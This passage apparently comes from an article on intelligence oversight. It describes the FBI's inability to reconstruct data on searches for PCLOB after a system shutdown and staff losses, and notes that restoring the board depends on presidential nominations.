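The agencies have also lost capacity. PCLOB asked how the 2021 change to the FBI's search settings had affected searches for foreigners. The FBI replied that it couldn't reconstruct the data because it had shut down a critical system and lost staff. Any of the rules above would need records that survive system shutdowns and staff losses.

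Congress can pass laws that require logs and fund auditors, but it can't restore the board by itself, because the president has to nominate new members before the Senate can confirm them.
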